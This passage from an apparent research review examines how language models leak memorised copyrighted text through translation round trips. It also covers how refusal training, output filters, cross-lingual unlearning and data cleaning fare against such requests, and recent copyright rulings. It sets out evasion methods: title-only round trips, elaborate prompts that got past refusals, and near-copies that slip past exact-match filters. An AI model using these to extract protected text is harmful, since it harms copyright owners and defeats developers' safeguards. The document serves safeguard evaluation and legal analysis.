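Most people who ask for a translation are not trying to extract anything, so it also matters how often memorised text appears in normal use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, from June 2026, compared prefixes from training documents with everyday sentences that do not appear in the training data. It tested three open base models, Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 32B, and searched their complete training data for every output.

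Near-verbatim overlap was 4 to 57 times higher with prefixes than with ordinary sentences, depending on the model and training data. The longest exact match in an output averaged 25 to 32 tokens with prefixes and 13 to 18 with ordinary sentences. Complete copies of at least 50 tokens made up 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs with prefixes and at most 0.03% with ordinary sentences.

The researchers summarise such comparisons in one number:

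propensity = f_ordinary / (f_ordinary + f_prefix)

Here f is the amount of text reproduced under each condition. A result of 0.5 means the two amounts are equal. Prefixes return 4 to 57 times as much text as ordinary sentences, so ordinary sentences score between about 0.02 and 0.2.

In one large exception, models given no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as with prefixes, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and training data. OLMo 3 scored 0.025 for near-verbatim overlap without a prompt and 0.009 with prefixes, which gives a propensity of about 0.74. Most of this text was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

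These were base models, and a chat model would respond differently to all of these inputs. A translation request can also give the model a much better cue than the ordinary sentences in the study, because it can concern one particular memorised passage. The study therefore suggests that memorised prose seldom appears in unrelated conversations, but does not show how often it appears in translations of well-known texts.

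### Filling in the row for round trips

The round trip needs no fine-tuning and no access to the weights. Its title-only form produces each passage twice, once in each language, so it needs about twice as much output as a direct request for the same passage. If providers charge by the token, each attempt would cost roughly twice as much. The cost per extracted passage cannot be calculated without a success rate.

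The closest measurements of yield concern other languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studied Bloomz, an open multilingual model that had memorised translations from a benchmark. The study replaced the source sentences with Llama's translations from a third language, then had Bloomz translate these into Tamil. In a few cases the new source shared almost no wording with the original, but Bloomz still scored between 20 and 60 out of 100 for overlap with the memorised Tamil. In other cases the new source was poor and Bloomz reproduced very little of the memorised text.

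Bloomz had probably learned the sentences as source-translation pairs, whereas an English novel may have no translation in the training data. The overlap score also does not require an exact match. Still, the result shows that a model can reproduce memorised wording from a source sentence it has not seen in that form, which is what the return leg requires.

*The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* reports round trips that returned the Chinese text almost exactly, but it gives no success rate. When the researchers ran DeepSeek a second time, one of these results became a paraphrase.

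To make the missing comparisons, a researcher could test direct requests and title-only round trips on passages from the books that Ahmed and colleagues tested, with recent novels as controls. Both methods should get the same total number of output tokens, because a round trip produces about twice as much output per attempt. The main result should be how many passages each method returned that the other did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a useful pair if they are still available, because only Claude declined direct requests. If round trips return passages that direct requests miss on both models, they probably do more than avoid refusals.

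## What the findings mean for safeguards and copyright

Developers can try to stop a model from reproducing memorised text by cleaning its training data, making it unlearn a text after training, training it to refuse some requests, or checking its answers with an output filter. A round trip is difficult for these safeguards because the same text leaves the system twice, once in a foreign language and once in English. Nobody appears to have measured how well the safeguards work against round trips, so the effects in the table are inferred from tests on other kinds of request.

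| Safeguard | Outward leg | Return leg | What developers should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Can stop a request that names a protected book | Less likely to act, since the user need not name the book | Refusal rates for each leg, in several languages and wordings |
| Exact-match filter on English | Lets the foreign version through | Blocks exact copies of listed texts, but not all near-copies | Near-copies and foreign versions as well as exact copies |
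| Unlearning in English only | May leave the content within reach of other languages | Unknown for exact prose | Foreign text as the cue, with the answer in English |
| Removing duplicates and private data before training | Leaves less to recall | Leaves less to recall | Memorisation in the finished model, with cues in several languages |

### Refusals depend on the request

Some safeguards react to what the user asks and others to the text in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have relied on different mixes of the two in 2024. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) asked chat models to recite 99 New York Times articles from the newspaper's lawsuit, 100 other older articles, and 90 articles that appeared after the models' training. They tried three requests, each more elaborate than the last. The table shows how often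 they discarded an answer because the model refused or a filter blocked it.

| Model and request | Lawsuit articles | Other older articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest request | 53% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4, most elaborate request | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus, simplest request | 73% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude Opus, most elaborate request | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Claude Opus could not have memorised the new articles, so its high refusal rate for them must have come mainly from the request. A more elaborate request got past most of these refusals. With GPT-4, the team discarded almost no answers except those about the lawsuit articles. It discarded a larger share of answers about these articles when it used the most elaborate request, probably because that request made the model copy more text for the filter to catch.

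A round trip changes the request but not the English that comes back, so it should be more likely to get past refusals like those of Claude Opus than to get past a filter like the one on GPT-4.

Later tests show how much refusals vary with the wording. When Duarte and colleagues asked models to continue passages from copyrighted books, Claude 3.7 refused 96.2% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.2%, GPT-4.1 2.9% and DeepSeek-V3 1.6%. But when Ahmed and colleagues made their direct request in the same year, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied and GPT-4.1 did not. A developer who tests only one wording could easily misjudge a model.

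Developers can train a model to refuse translation requests too. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, and found that GPT-4o refused more than 95% of requests to translate copyrighted content, while the other models refused fewer than 12%. However, a high refusal rate also affects the many people who have good reasons to translate a protected text, such as a publisher with a licence or a reader who wants to understand a paragraph.

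Refusing to translate the text back into English is harder, since the model would have to recognise that a French passage comes from an English book. That may be possible for well-known novels, which GPT-4o often recognised from new translations in tests by Srivastava and colleagues. But a model that refused whenever it recognised a book would also refuse people who want help reading a French edition.

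### Output filters and near-copies

An output filter compares an answer with a list of protected texts before the user sees it. Freeman and colleagues inferred how OpenAI's filter worked in 2024 from slow responses and from a marker that the developer interface returned with blocked answers. The filter covered passages from a documentary film and some, but not all, New York Times articles.

The filter also blocked answers when the user typed in the protected text and asked the model to repeat it, so it would probably have blocked the return leg of a full-text round trip even if the model had memorised nothing. Freeman and colleagues call such a filter an implicit admission that the model is producing infringing copies. Their own repetition test weakens that argument, because it shows that the text in a blocked answer can come from the user instead of the model's weights.

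An exact-match filter on English text would not catch the translation, which shares almost no word sequences with the original. It could catch the passage when the model translates it back into English, but only if the filter's list includes the passage and the model reproduces it unchanged.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, tested how much a perfect filter of this kind would achieve. Before the model adds a token, their filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data and, if so, makes the model choose another. To make the check fast, they stored the sequences in a compact form that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally blocks a harmless one. The list for an 800-gigabyte training set was 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out sequences that were not repeated.

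The filter reduced copying, but the GPT-Neo models often changed a word or a punctuation mark and then continued the memorised text. Similarity to the original stayed at about 0.6 BLEU regardless of model size. Even a perfect filter can leave most of a passage intact, because changing five tokens in a 50-token passage, one at the end of every ten, is enough to avoid every forbidden sequence. The other 45 tokens can match the original exactly, and the passage would then still count as near-verbatim under tests that allow five edits.

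A filter like this may be even weaker on the return leg of a round trip. If it blocks a word, the model can use the foreign text to find a synonym and then return to the author's next phrase. A model continuing an English passage has no foreign text to follow, so it may drift from the original after a forced change.

Ippolito and colleagues found similar problems in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. Besides the code with French variable names, Copilot produced near-copies in response to ordinary prompts. These differed slightly from the original code in capital letters, spelling or spacing, so users could get around the filter without trying to.

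A developer could translate every foreign-language answer into English and compare its meaning with the protected texts. This might catch the first step of the round trip, when the model produces memorised text in another language, but it would also flag licensed translations and passages that users had supplied themselves. Anyone testing such a filter should therefore include control texts and report how many legitimate translations it blocks.

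Several safeguards can also act at once. Duarte and colleagues overcame most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals but recovered relatively little text from it. They suspect that separate filters in Google's system were responsible. A researcher who uses only a company's public interface cannot easily tell whether a round trip failed because of a filter or because the model had not memorised the text, but the company can check.

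### Unlearning in one language

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular material from a finished model. It is much cheaper than training a new model without that material, and a developer might use it when a person or a copyright owner asks for something to be deleted.

Most of the evidence on unlearning across languages comes from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model all the answers, so they know what it learned and in which language, and then make it unlearn the answers about a few of the authors.

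In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. After learning the facts in English, Qwen2.5 7B scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors it would later unlearn. Unlearning those facts in English cut the score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German cut it by only 17, in Turkish by 16, in Russian by 13 and in Chinese by 7.

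Unlearning in English sometimes had a large effect on facts that the model had learned in another language. It cut the German score by 41 points out of 90 and the Turkish score by 55 out of 99. However, it cut the Russian score by only 10 out of 95 and did not lower the Chinese score. Developers therefore cannot rely on unlearning in English to carry over to other languages.

Another of their tests resembles the return leg of a round trip. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 when it answered German questions in German. When the team told it to answer the same questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The gain was 27 to 30 points for questions in Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The model could evidently use a foreign-language question to retrieve a fact it had learned in English, even when it could not express the answer in the language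 of the question.

After unlearning, a developer who checks only whether the model answers German questions in German could miss much of the information it retains. A more revealing test would use foreign-language questions and require English answers.

Xiang and colleagues also found signs that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it. By adjusting the model's internal states as it answered, they recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma 2. This requires access to the weights, so users of a chat product cannot do it. Still, a model's refusal to answer after unlearning is poor evidence that the information is gone.

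In *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the model Aya-Expanse 8B learned the same kind of facts in ten languages. After unlearning in English, it named a made-up prize when asked in English what one author had won, but still gave the correct answer, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. The model had also learned this fact in French, so the example shows that a French copy can survive English unlearning. It does not show that asking in French gave access to an English copy.

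Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the language it is done in, though some of their figures show a considerable effect in other languages. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the correct Russian answers to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of the correct English answers to 20%. Their measure averages over tokens, so the effect on a complete answer is much larger. If each token in a ten-token answer keeps 38% of its probability, the whole answer keeps about 0.006%. A fall of that size would make an exact 50-token match almost impossible.

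Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, compared six unlearning methods in five languages and found that most failed outside the language used for unlearning. The exception was their own method, which identifies the part of the weights associated with the unwanted facts and removes it. Unlearning in several languages at once also worked better on a language that had been left out than unlearning in only one, and newer models gave better results than older ones.

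*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes models that, after English-only unlearning, answer in a different language from the question. A test that looks for the forgotten material only in the expected language could miss it in such an answer and count the unlearning as successful.

These experiments concern facts, and Xiang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its meaning was right. The results may not hold for a novelist's exact sentences, because a model could lose the wording and keep the plot. To test unlearning against round trips, a developer would need to make a model unlearn a memorised passage in English and then check whether a translation of it still brings back the original words.

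### Cleaning the data before training

Removing repeated text before training works against both legs of the round trip, since a model cannot return wording it never memorised. It also depends less on the language of the request than the other safeguards do. But Ippolito and colleagues point out that a model may still memorise a passage that appears only once. A search for duplicate files can also miss a famous paragraph that thousands of web pages quote, and a search for matching words will not link a novel to its translations.

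The same reasoning applies to private data. If a phone number appears only on an English page and the developer removes it from the training data, no translated prompt can extract it. But Nazare and colleagues note that tools for removing personal details work poorly on very large, uncurated collections, and that researchers have mostly evaluated privacy protections in one language. Their results with translated pages are a reason to test these protections in several languages.

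Differential privacy is a training method that mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single example can affect the model, but it makes training more expensive and the model less capable.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

The English text from a round trip could infringe copyright, and it could also be evidence that the model contains a copy of the work. The foreign version could infringe too, even if the model never reproduces the original English, because translating a protected book normally requires the owner's permission.

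If the model itself is a copy, the developer could be infringing by storing or distributing it, so blocking a few answers may not be enough. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article discusses, but had no clients as of July 2026.

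Whether a round trip would meet that test depends on its form and how often it works. A title-only request takes one ordinary sentence and no technical skill. If such requests regularly returned long passages, it would be hard to deny that extraction was straightforward. The copyright owner's argument would be much weaker if one attempt in several hundred worked and the user needed the original book to recognise the successful output. A full-text round trip would not help the copyright owner. Without a measured success rate, no one can say which of these describes real models.

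The test becomes harder to apply when a model refuses a direct request but outputs the text through a round trip. A developer could block the round trip too. Extraction would then no longer be straightforward, and a court might find no copy in the model, even though its weights had not changed.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in their 2025 essay that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised, however hard the text is to extract. On this view, a successful round trip would reveal a copy that already existed, and blocking round trips would not remove it.

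Cooper co-wrote both works. The essay argues about what the law's definition of a copy covers, while the later article predicts what judges will do, so the two contradict each other less directly than they may seem to.

### Rulings in Munich and London

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), memorising a text counts as reproducing it, because the model holds the work in a physical form and a user can make it perceptible indirectly. The court inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the answers to simple prompts.

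LG München I (2025) also dealt with who is responsible for a model's answer. It accepted that control can pass from the company to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompt is simple. A title-only round trip could plausibly count as a simple prompt. A user who asks for a translation out of interest has probably not provoked the output, while one who chooses translation to get past a refusal comes closer to doing so. The headnotes do not cover the latter case.

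Even if a court held the user responsible for the output, that output could still be evidence that the model had memorised the text. The developer might then be liable for the copy in the model but not for the copy on the user's screen.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it disagreed with the ruling, which it said covered "a limited set of lyrics". The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reported that the company appealed in December 2025. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

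On July 31, 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a US company whose model generates music, in a case about six well-known songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court again relied on outputs from relatively simple prompts and treated memorisation as reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still hold a recognisable picture or song. By that reasoning, a round trip that returned a passage with a few changed words could still be evidence of a copy.

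The order against Suno covers the model as well as its outputs. It requires the company to stop storing the songs as parameters, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. Munich Regional Court I (2026) also prohibited altered versions of the songs. A filter that blocks only exact copies would do little to satisfy such an order.

In 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a different type of model. It held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images.

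US courts have so far dealt mainly with training and outputs. Two federal judges in California found in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A court in New York allowed The New York Times to pursue its claim that the outputs of OpenAI's models were too similar to its articles.

In a copyright case, it could matter who ran the round trip and why. Freeman and colleagues doubt that a court would necessarily accept copies that a plaintiff's own lawyers elicited as proof of direct infringement. A publisher that extracted a chapter through hundreds of round trips might therefore have good evidence of what the model memorised, but little evidence that ordinary readers were using the model as a substitute for the book. Freeman and colleagues also suggest that a developer's efforts to prevent copying could help show that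 it did not intend users to infringe.
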